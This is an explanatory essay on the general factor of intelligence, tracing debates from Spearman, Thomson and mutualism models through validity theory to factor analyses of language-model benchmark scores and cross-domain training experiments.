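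Measurement error weakens correlations, and Spearman corrected for this. He took two groups of tests and divided the average correlation between the groups by √(a × b), where a and b are the average correlations within each group. For twelve pairs of groups chosen at random, the result averaged 1.00, as expected if the groups have only one thing in common. Closely related subjects were an exception. Two Latin exercises correlated at 0.66 with each other, two French exercises at 0.71, and the Latin exercises with the French ones at 0.59. The corrected figure is 0.59/√(0.66 × 0.71) = 0.86, so each language also involved something specific to that language.

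Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate only because they all depend, to varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The only other data he knew of that could test the hierarchy came from students at Columbia University, and they fitted it only partly. He attributed this to students concentrating on the subjects they needed, which is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results.

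### A statistic or a cause

The general factor in human test scores is usually written g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component of a set of cognitive tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. That share mostly reflects the size of the correlations between the tests. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With 16 tests and correlations of 0.5, the share is 53 percent, whatever caused the correlations.

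Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, examined whether different sets of tests yield the same general factor. Their 436 adult participants, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their spouses, took 42 tests from three batteries. Separate groups of psychologists had designed the batteries with different ideas about the structure of mental ability. Johnson and colleagues grouped the tests in each battery into narrower abilities, such as memory or spatial ability, and extracted a general factor from each battery. The three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

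This result rules out the idea that g is an arbitrary product of the tests a psychologist chooses. All three batteries included a vocabulary test, but that overlap is unlikely to account for such close agreement. It is less clear what the agreement implies about the mind.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in the scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all the tests. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If we take readings from several poor thermometers in many places, factor analysis will find one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarizes many correlated quantities, but a rise in the index doesn't cause companies to prosper.

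Explaining why people differ is also distinct from explaining how one person's mind works. For example, knowing that practice explains why some people play chess better than others tells us very little about how anyone chooses a move. Similarly, van der Maas and colleagues point out that finding one factor in the differences between people does not imply that the brain has one module for general intelligence.

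### Thomson's overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the hierarchy can arise without a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to imitate ten tests. Each throw of 145 dice represented one boy, and the boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to that test. 109 of the dice counted toward only one test each, and the other 36 each counted toward several tests, but never more than five.

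Two of the tests, for example, used 20 and 21 dice and had five in common. Their expected correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the geometric mean of the two totals, or 5/√(20 × 21) = 0.24. Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 imaginary boys and applied the criterion Spearman then used to detect a general factor. A value of 1 indicated that one was present, and they got 1.04. Thomson also calculated that the expected correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those a true general factor would produce, so more than a thousand boys would be needed to tell the two apart.

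Thomson had arranged these dice deliberately, which Spearman objected to, but random overlap produces the same pattern. Suppose the mind contains N independent elements, each with the same variance across people, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. The first test draws a fraction p₁ of the elements at random, and the second draws a fraction p₂.

1. The first test uses p₁N elements and the second uses p₂N.
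2. A given element is in both tests with probability p₁p₂, so on average they have p₁p₂N elements in common.
3. Only the common elements make the two scores vary together. If each element has a variance of 1, the expected covariance of the scores is p₁p₂N, and their variances are p₁N and p₂N.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

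If each test uses half the elements, the expected correlation between two tests is 0.5. With 1,000 elements, each test would use 500 and the two would share about 250, which is half of 500. A test that uses 64 percent of the elements and one that uses 16 percent would have an expected correlation of √(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32.

Since √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ × √p₂, the expected correlations are exactly those that a single general factor would produce if each test had a loading of √p on it. The match is only approximate when there are few elements. With a single factor, any four tests satisfy r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson (1951) worked through every possible overlap for small imaginary minds. The difference between the two products averaged zero, with a variance of 0.040 for six elements and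 0.018 for twelve. The variance would be tiny with anything like the number of elements in a real mind.

If tests in every battery draw on one large pool of elements, all three batteries will yield the same general factor. Thomson's model therefore predicts, as Spearman's does, that the general factors from the three batteries will have correlations close to 1.00. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and concludes that the two are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

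Thomson thought the good fit of one factor, or of a few, suggested that the mind has hardly any structure, since the pattern arises when tests can draw on any combination of elements. Many psychologists took the same fit as evidence of a definite structure. Thomson concluded that the correlations could not settle whether general ability exists, not that it is a fiction.

One difficulty for the model is that some pairs of intelligence tests correlate at about 0.75, which would require each test to use about three quarters of the mind. Thomson replied that similar tests may draw on a smaller pool within it. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarizes three later objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few elements. Second, recalling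 digits forward correlates only modestly with recalling them backward, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, whereas overlapping elements should make impairments general.

### Process overlap and mutualism

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which keeps Thomson's idea of overlap but not his random draws. On their account, a test item requires several mental processes. Some, such as handling words or spatial patterns, are specific to a domain. Others, such as controlling attention, serve many domains and are needed more often. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains, no single process is necessary for every item on every test, so there is no general ability, even though all the tests correlate.

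The theory is easier to test than Thomson's because it names some of the overlapping processes. It also fits the strong correlation between intelligence and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Although the theory rejects a general ability, it is closer to Spearman's position than that rejection suggests. If attention control entered into nearly every item, the two theories would differ mainly over whether a single factor affects every item or nearly every item.

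In the mutualism model of van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. Better short-term memory, for instance, makes it easier to learn good strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient. The idea came from ecology. In a group of lakes, clean water, plentiful plants and diverse fish may all occur together because each supports the others, even though no single underlying quality causes them all.

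In the model, each ability xᵢ grows according to this equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate of growth. The first term on the right describes growth that slows as the ability approaches a limit, Kᵢ, which depends on a person's biology and environment, while aᵢ sets the speed. The second term adds up the help from all the other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i. Growth stops when the right side is zero, which gives:

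xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In one simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 imaginary people 16 abilities each. They drew every limit Kᵢ independently, so that a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. They set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. Solving the equation for these values gives:

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

Every ability therefore depends partly on the same sum. The expected correlation between any two abilities is 0.51, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. A model with one general factor fitted the results well. When abilities helped each other more within four groups than between them, the simulation reproduced the hierarchy found in real test data, with four narrower factors below a general one.

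Van der Maas and colleagues argue that calling the sum of the limits a general factor would be misleading. One person may have a high sum because of exceptionally high limits for memory, another because of exceptionally high limits for language, and a third because none of the limits is low. On Spearman's hypothesis, by contrast, people with the same g have the same amount of one thing.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is stable from about age three, whereas mutualism implies that the correlations should grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed the premise of his objection. In any case, the simulation shows only that mutualism could produce the pattern, and it used values of M that nobody had measured in children.

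### What training and schooling change

Since these models can produce the same correlations, one might try to tell them apart by intervening and seeing which scores change. If g is a cause, practice on a single test should improve that test without changing g, while anything that raised g should improve all the tests, especially those with high loadings. In Thomson's model, practice that strengthened some elements would improve scores on every test that uses them. In the mutualism simulation, raising the limit of one ability by 1 would eventually raise that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19, about a sixth as much. A temporary boost that left the limits unchanged would fade.

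Training studies have mostly found narrow gains. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons between people who trained their working memory and people who did not. Training improved performance on other working-memory tasks. But there was no convincing evidence that it improved reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic when the control group also did an activity, so that both groups had similar expectations and attention from the researchers. This is evidence against abilities strongly improving one another, at least over weeks or months. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that transfer is often weak and note that their model requires only weak interactions.

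Schooling has broader effects. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants and estimated the gain from an additional year of schooling separately for three study designs. Studies that compared people with different amounts of schooling, after adjusting for an earlier intelligence test, found a gain of about 1.2 IQ points. Studies of policy changes, such as a rise in the school-leaving age, found about 2.1 points. Studies of children born just before or after the school-entry cutoff, who are nearly the same age but have had different amounts of schooling, found about 5.2 points. The second and third designs are more convincing evidence of causation because families did not choose the difference in schooling. The gains extended to all the broad types of ability tested.

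Education may raise scores on many tests without raising g, because school teaches many skills. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied this in 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at age 70. The data best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, with no effect through g. But the study was observational, and adjusting for one childhood test may not remove every earlier difference between people who stayed at school and people who left.

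Such analyses rely on the idea of measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two groups, or two occasions, if people with the same value of the latent variable have the same expected score in both. In a one-factor model, a person's score on a test is:

score = τ + λg + e

Here λ (lambda) is the loading, τ (tau) is the expected score when g is zero, and e is everything specific to that test or due to chance. Invariance requires both groups to have the same λ and τ, and stricter versions also require the same variance of e.

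Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and a year of school raises g by half a standard deviation. Average scores should rise by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 standard deviations. If they rise by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 instead, no single change in g can explain the gains. The third test's τ has changed, meaning that people with the same g now score higher on it, perhaps because the school taught its content.

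Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied this kind of analysis to the Flynn effect, the large rise in IQ scores across generations during the twentieth century. Invariance between generations failed in five data sets, so the rise was not simply an increase in the factors that the tests are supposed to measure.

Even a perfect result would not show that g is a cause. In Thomson's model, improving every element by the same amount would raise each test score, in standard deviations, in proportion to the test's loading, √p, just as a rise in g would. A failure of invariance is more informative, but it shows only that the particular change under study did not work through g alone. Some other change still might.

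### The case for a causal general factor

Defenders of a causal g can point to several separate lines of evidence that agree. The positive manifold appears in every population studied, and batteries built on different theories yield nearly the same factor. Krakauer notes that g strongly predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. It is substantially heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for much of the variation between people, as Haworth (2009) reports from dozens of family, twin and adoption studies. There is also some evidence of a general factor in mice, where schooling cannot explain it.

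Simple tasks may be the strongest evidence against Thomson. Spearman estimated that, after correction for error, the ability to tell two tones apart correlated with general intelligence at 0.94, compared with 0.86 for mathematics. If Thomson were right, a task this simple should draw on few elements and so correlate weakly with general intelligence. The high correlation fits better with a property that affects almost everything the brain does, such as the speed or reliability of its signals. Such a property need not be a separate module, and we would not expect a few weeks of memory exercises to change it, which is consistent with the disappointing results of training.

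A defender of the general factor can add that the rival models share much with that view. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's theory restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. If a person's total stock of working elements affects their score on every test, it is unclear why that total shouldn't count as general ability.

This case makes a broad biological influence on test scores likely, but it does not establish that there is only one. Heritability does not distinguish between the models, because genes could equally well affect Thomson's elements or the separate limits in the mutualism model. Spearman's figure for pitch came from a small sample and a large correction, and van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the findings Jensen and Eysenck cited are robust. Above all, a century of research has suggested many possible causes, including mental speed,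 working memory and brain size. Several seem to matter, but none is generally accepted as the single source of g.

### Three accounts of validity

Whether an intelligence test is a valid measure of general intelligence depends partly on what "valid" means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three influential accounts of validity, which lead to different conclusions about g.

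Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the first of these accounts in 1955. On their view, a theoretical quantity gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other quantities and to things we can observe. A test is valid if its scores show those relations. g does very well by this standard because its scores correlate as expected with school results, job performance and the general factors of other batteries. But those correlations could hold equally well if Thomson were right. Denny Borsboom, who defends a rival account, objects that few psychological terms have networks detailed enough to pick out one quantity.

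Samuel Messick and Michael Kane assess the argument for interpreting or using a score in a particular way. Reynolds describes Kane's version as a sequence of inferences, with more ambitious inferences needing more support. On this approach, the verdict on g depends on how the scores are interpreted or used. An employer who uses test scores to predict success in training needs evidence that the scores predict it for similar applicants. According to Messick, the employer also needs to consider the consequences of selecting people this way. Whether g is a cause hardly matters to this employer, but it matters a great deal to someone who cites a child's low score as a reason to expect little benefit from teaching. The schooling studies count against that inference.

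On Borsboom's own account, which is the strictest, a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and differences in it move the mercury. An intelligence test would validly measure g if Spearman's hypothesis were true, but not if the mutualism model were true, however well the test predicted success at school or work. Under that model, two people could get the same score through entirely different strengths.

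## The general factor across language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Scores on different benchmarks again correlate positively, usually more strongly than test scores do in people. Developers can also run an experiment that is difficult with people. They can retrain one copy of a model, leave another unchanged, and see which scores change.

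### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single benchmark can compare only systems of roughly similar strength. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on the very difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while the later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on the much easier WinoGrande. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts systems from different years on one scale by linking benchmarks through systems that have taken both easier and harder ones.

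Its formula is Rasch's with one addition:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4), WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

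| System's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI sharply separates systems whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it barely distinguishes among much stronger or much weaker ones. WeirdML separates systems less sharply but over a wider range.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, and gives each system a 90 percent interval as well as a single number. It includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. The calculation does not use release dates, developers or computing power. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

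Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. (A rank correlation compares the order of the systems and ignores the size of the gaps.) High correlations are expected because the index is made from these same benchmarks. The low end of the range is more informative, because it shows that for at least one benchmark the index gives only a rough idea of which systems do best.

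The meaning of "general" also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the systems would be the same. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows the effect of this choice by recalculating each system's capability from benchmarks in a single domain, such as mathematics. A system that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a system rated 160, and less well elsewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized system may get a low rating despite being very capable in its own field.

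### Evidence for one dimension

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac report one of the largest factor analyses of AI systems. They took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used the available questions to assemble 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores.

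The comparison with people is limited in several ways. Nine of the 12 tests drew their questions from a single multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. Their tests were also much longer than human ones, which reduces measurement error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac identified near-duplicate models mainly by score, name and size, so two models with very different names could both remain in the sample even if their developers had fine-tuned the same original. The 591 models therefore probably provide far fewer than 591 independent observations.

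The researchers had used a standard theory of human abilities to predict four narrower factors below the general one, but the fitted model contained negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor fitted poorly. They accepted a model with a general factor, one additional factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra correlations between pairs of similar tests. They chose this model after examining the data, so its good fit is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

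Other data sets show the same broad pattern. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among benchmarks in its database. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

High correlations across all benchmarks can undermine claims that a benchmark measures a specific ability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) points out that mathematics benchmarks should correlate more with one another than with history quizzes. Otherwise there is no evidence that they measure mathematical ability rather than a general tendency to do well on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, which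 is some evidence for separate abilities, but not strong evidence.

### Evidence for several dimensions

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling (predicting the next word in a text). Together, the factors accounted for 82 percent of the variation. The statistical model fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. They said a poor fit was to be expected with so few language models.

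This result conflicts less with Ilić and Gignac's than it seems to. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modeling, which a general factor above the three could explain. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of a sufficiently diverse set of tests for AI. Models that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modeling (−0.50). This is harder to reconcile with a single ability, because if one ability determined performance on every task, a change to a model should not be associated with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

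More recent benchmarks also show a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component had positive weights of similar size on the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variation. The second was barely larger than expected from random data. Systems scored high on it if they did well at operating computers and office tasks but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

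Epoch AI filled in the missing scores in this table using the scores of similar systems, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

A version of the index from September 2026 estimates four abilities for each system: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, agentic work (long tasks that involve many steps) and older question-answering tests. It includes groups of people as well as AI systems, and a single scale can't fit both because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did.

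However, only 6 percent of the table was filled in, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting program found different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the developers of this version required experts to be at least as good as ordinary people at everything and assumed that each new release in a family of models would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs gave a second solution, which had the same four abilities but placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on agentic work. The data are therefore good evidence against a single dimension for people and machines together, but weak evidence for these particular four abilities.

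### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer examined whether the structure changes over time by analyzing each period separately. The table shows the results for four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Systems | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
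| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 percent as a sign that systems are becoming more specialized, particularly since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is possible, but as Krakauer acknowledges, four systems are too few to establish it. A correlation of 0.43 from four cases has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.90 to 0.98.

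Another possible explanation is that by late 2024 the best systems were close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks. When scores differ by only a few points, accidents of the test setup account for more of the difference, and correlations fall even if the systems' abilities are as closely linked as before. When Krakauer added systems one at a time to a single sample, the first component's share stayed above 90 percent.

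The analysis also removes the first component and examines the correlations that remain. On a battery of five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the ten averaged −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialized abilities hidden beneath the general factor, but nearly the same average follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each system's five remainders must add up to about zero. If the remainders also have similar variances, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever the systems are like.

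The individual pairs may be more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated at 0.59, and school mathematics and programming at 0.53. But the first correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two middle periods, and the samples are too small to show whether that was a real change.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much as they do now. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take separate work to improve. These abilities rise together because customers want systems that are good at everything and developers pay to improve them all.

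AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. When developers began training large models to predict the next word of ordinary web text, however, those models overtook specialized systems on many language tasks at once.

A little algebra shows why the table of scores hardly helps to decide between the two. Suppose a system's score on benchmark j is

score = c + sⱼ

where c is the same on every benchmark and sⱼ is specific to one. If c has variance V across systems, and the specific parts are independent with a variance of 1, then any two benchmarks correlate at V/(V + 1). With V = 2.7, the correlation is 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found.

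In the deep world, c is an ability inside the system. In the contingent world, it is the amount the developer spent on every domain, and each domain's share of the money bought separate progress in that domain. Both worlds have the same equation, so they give the same correlations, first component and success at filling in missing scores. More systems and benchmarks would allow a better estimate of V, but would not show what c is.

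Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and agentic work, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had invested less. This counts against the most extreme deep world, in which no developer could specialize at all, but is compatible with a mixed world in which systems have both a strong general ability and some separate skills.

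A better test, which Epoch AI also suggests, would be to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, with items that are not in any training data, correlate with the general dimension. In the contingent world nobody would have paid for progress on such a task, so the correlation should be weak. But outsiders rarely know what a system saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

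Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use with people: completing abstract patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating oneself, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten recent models, results on these tests correlated positively with ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But some systems with high general scores failed in surprising ways. In one version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when the image came with a text description, although the text added no information about the state of the search. People found the image version easy. The general dimension therefore gives some information about performance on new tasks, but a change of format can matter more than a system's position on that dimension.

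### Size, release date and training data

Benchmark scores can also correlate because larger and newer models tend to do better on most tests. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modeling.

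Release date has an even clearer effect. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for 47 percent of the variation in scores on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K (a correlation of 0.69) and 72 percent on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond (a correlation of 0.85). If the two benchmarks shared only a tendency for scores to rise with time, we would still expect them to correlate at about 0.58, the product of those two correlations. After Krakauer removed the time trend from every benchmark, the correlation between these two was 0.47, and the first component's share of the variance across five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 percent. Much of the general factor therefore remains after accounting for date.

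Training data are a third common cause and much harder to measure. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, as Krakauer notes, so their systems may have picked up the same skills from the same pages. Contamination could also raise a system's scores on many benchmarks together, because a developer who collects more of the web will probably collect leaked items from many of them.

If larger models have more of some general capacity, then removing the effect of size also removes part of that capacity. Experiments on size are some of the better evidence against the extreme contingent world. Ilić and Gignac describe one in which researchers built Google's PaLM 2 in four sizes, from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though not evenly. A single change therefore raised scores on many tasks without separate work on each.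 The tasks still need not share one ability, because a larger model may just absorb more of everything in its training data. The gains would then resemble those in Thomson's model of overlapping elements.

Kearns tries to give size its proper place. Factor models such as Ilić and Gignac's ignore it, and as a result, Kearns argues, their dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. The main alternative is the observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues (2024). They took the first three principal components of 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks as measures of capability, and assumed that within a family of models each capability grows with computing power:

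capability = t × log(computing power) + v

The numbers t and v differ between families, so one developer may get more from the same computing power than another. Ruan and colleagues used these capabilities to predict performance on more complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks, and their predictions were better than those based on computing power alone. Kearns objects that principal components treat measurement error as ability, and that the first component again mostly reflects size.

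In Kearns's own model, a language model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, and the scores are assumed to contain measurement error. On results from Hugging Face's public leaderboard, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis after adjusting for the number of adjustable values, and the dominant factor disappeared. Its capability estimates also predicted scores on held-out tasks more accurately than the observational scaling law did.

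Predicting scores on held-out tasks is a stronger test than reproducing known scores. However, the held-out tasks came from the same collection as the others, a set of difficult language and reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard. The test supports Kearns's description of how scores vary across these models. It does not show what would happen if a developer improved one capability and left the rest alone, because it compared existing models without changing any of them.

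### Ability and difficulty defined by each other

Voudouris and colleagues have a more basic objection to scores like these. When ability and difficulty are estimated from the same results, each is defined by the other, and neither estimate shows what makes an item difficult. Two items of equal difficulty might require completely different skills, and nobody could use the difficulty estimate to write a third item just as hard.

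They also object that the estimates depend on which systems are in the analysis. Adding strong systems or removing weak ones changes the estimates, but a system's capability can't depend on which other systems someone tests.

Part of this dependence is harmless because it affects only the scale's zero point and unit, which Epoch AI fixes by convention. A defender of the Rasch model can also reply that, if the model is correct, the gap in difficulty between two items is the same whoever takes them. For example, a system with ability 1 solves items of difficulty 0 and 1 with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.50, while a system with ability 3 solves them with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. For both systems, the odds of success are about 2.7 times higher on the easier item. Weak and strong systems should therefore give the same estimate of the gap, apart from chance variation, and a researcher can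 check this by fitting the model to each group separately.

The reply fails when systems have different strengths. Suppose some systems specialize in code and average 80 percent on a coding benchmark and 40 percent on a vision benchmark, while the others specialize in vision and have the opposite scores. If three quarters of the systems are coding specialists, the average is 70 percent for coding and 50 percent for vision, so vision looks harder. If three quarters are vision specialists, the averages are reversed. A new system that has been tested only on the vision benchmark and scored 60 percent would be above average in the first group and below average in the second, so its estimated capability would be higher in the first. This matters because tables of AI scores have many gaps, and because Claudiness suggests that developers specialize.

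Voudouris and colleagues accept that the problem is not inherent in item response theory. Psychologists often combine these models with a theory of what makes a task hard. In one memory test, for example, people must remember a list despite distracting items. Theory predicts that the test is harder when the distracting items are the list items in a different order. Researchers can therefore specify a source of difficulty before anyone takes the test, and the statistical model makes the measurement more precise. Most applications to AI have no such theory, so their estimates are best understood as comparisons among the systems and benchmarks in the table.

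### Networks of expected relations

Freiesleben recommends Cronbach and Meehl's account of validity for language models over the other two. Borsboom's account would require something like reasoning to exist inside the system and cause its scores. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular city, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. Messick and Kane's account explains how to justify a particular use of a score, but Freiesleben argues that it gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" means.

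On the account Freiesleben prefers, researchers would write down a nomological network before designing any benchmark. A network for reasoning would include the narrow tasks that belong to reasoning, such as continuing number sequences, solving logical puzzles and planning several steps ahead. It would also state how reasoning should relate to other abilities, such as working memory. Researchers would then write tests for each part of the network and check whether the scores show the expected relations. This order makes a "reasoning benchmark" less likely to consist of whatever questions were easy to collect.

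Borsboom objects that such networks are rarely detailed enough. Freiesleben replies that this may be a practical limitation of research on people, who, unlike language models, can't take hundreds of tests.

Freiesleben suggests starting from the standard theory of human abilities, partly because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they do when it describes humans. Ilić and Gignac's study illustrates the risk of this approach, since they predicted four factors from the same theory and did not find them. Either their tests were poor measures of those abilities, or abilities in language models have a different structure. Freiesleben allows for the second possibility and expects the theory to need revision.

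A network of correlations alone could not distinguish the deep explanation from the contingent one, however many tests it included. It would also need predictions about the effects of interventions, such as which other abilities should improve after training in mathematics.

### Training in one domain and testing the others

In the most direct experiment, researchers take two copies of the same model, train one further on mathematics only, and test both on programming, science, planning and other tasks. In the extreme deep world, mathematics training can work only by raising the one underlying ability, so the trained copy should improve on every task, whereas in the extreme contingent world it should improve only in mathematics.

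If the deep explanation is correct, each test should improve in proportion to its loading on the general factor. Factor analysis gives the same kind of prediction for schooling and g. If training raised Ilić and Gignac's general factor by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, test scores should rise by 0.64 to 0.96 standard deviations, with the largest gain on a test of statistics, algebra and econometrics.

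The comparison copy should get an equal amount of training in something else. Any further training may teach a model to follow answer-format instructions or to work longer before answering, which would raise many scores without improving the skills the tests are meant to measure.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an experiment of this kind. They first compared more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason. Most that had improved in mathematics did not improve similarly in other domains. Because these models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is correct. The copies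 trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other domains, whereas those trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some of their general abilities.

A higher mathematics score went with better results elsewhere after one kind of training and worse results after the other, even though both used only mathematics. This is a problem for any simple reading of the correlations, because no one could have predicted how a rise in a model's mathematics score would affect its other scores without knowing how the developer had raised it.

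How much training transfers also depends on the domain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and table interpretation. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily after reinforcement learning in other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and table interpretation improved substantially only after training in the same domain. They attribute the difference to the pretraining data, in which the first three domains are common and the other three are rare.

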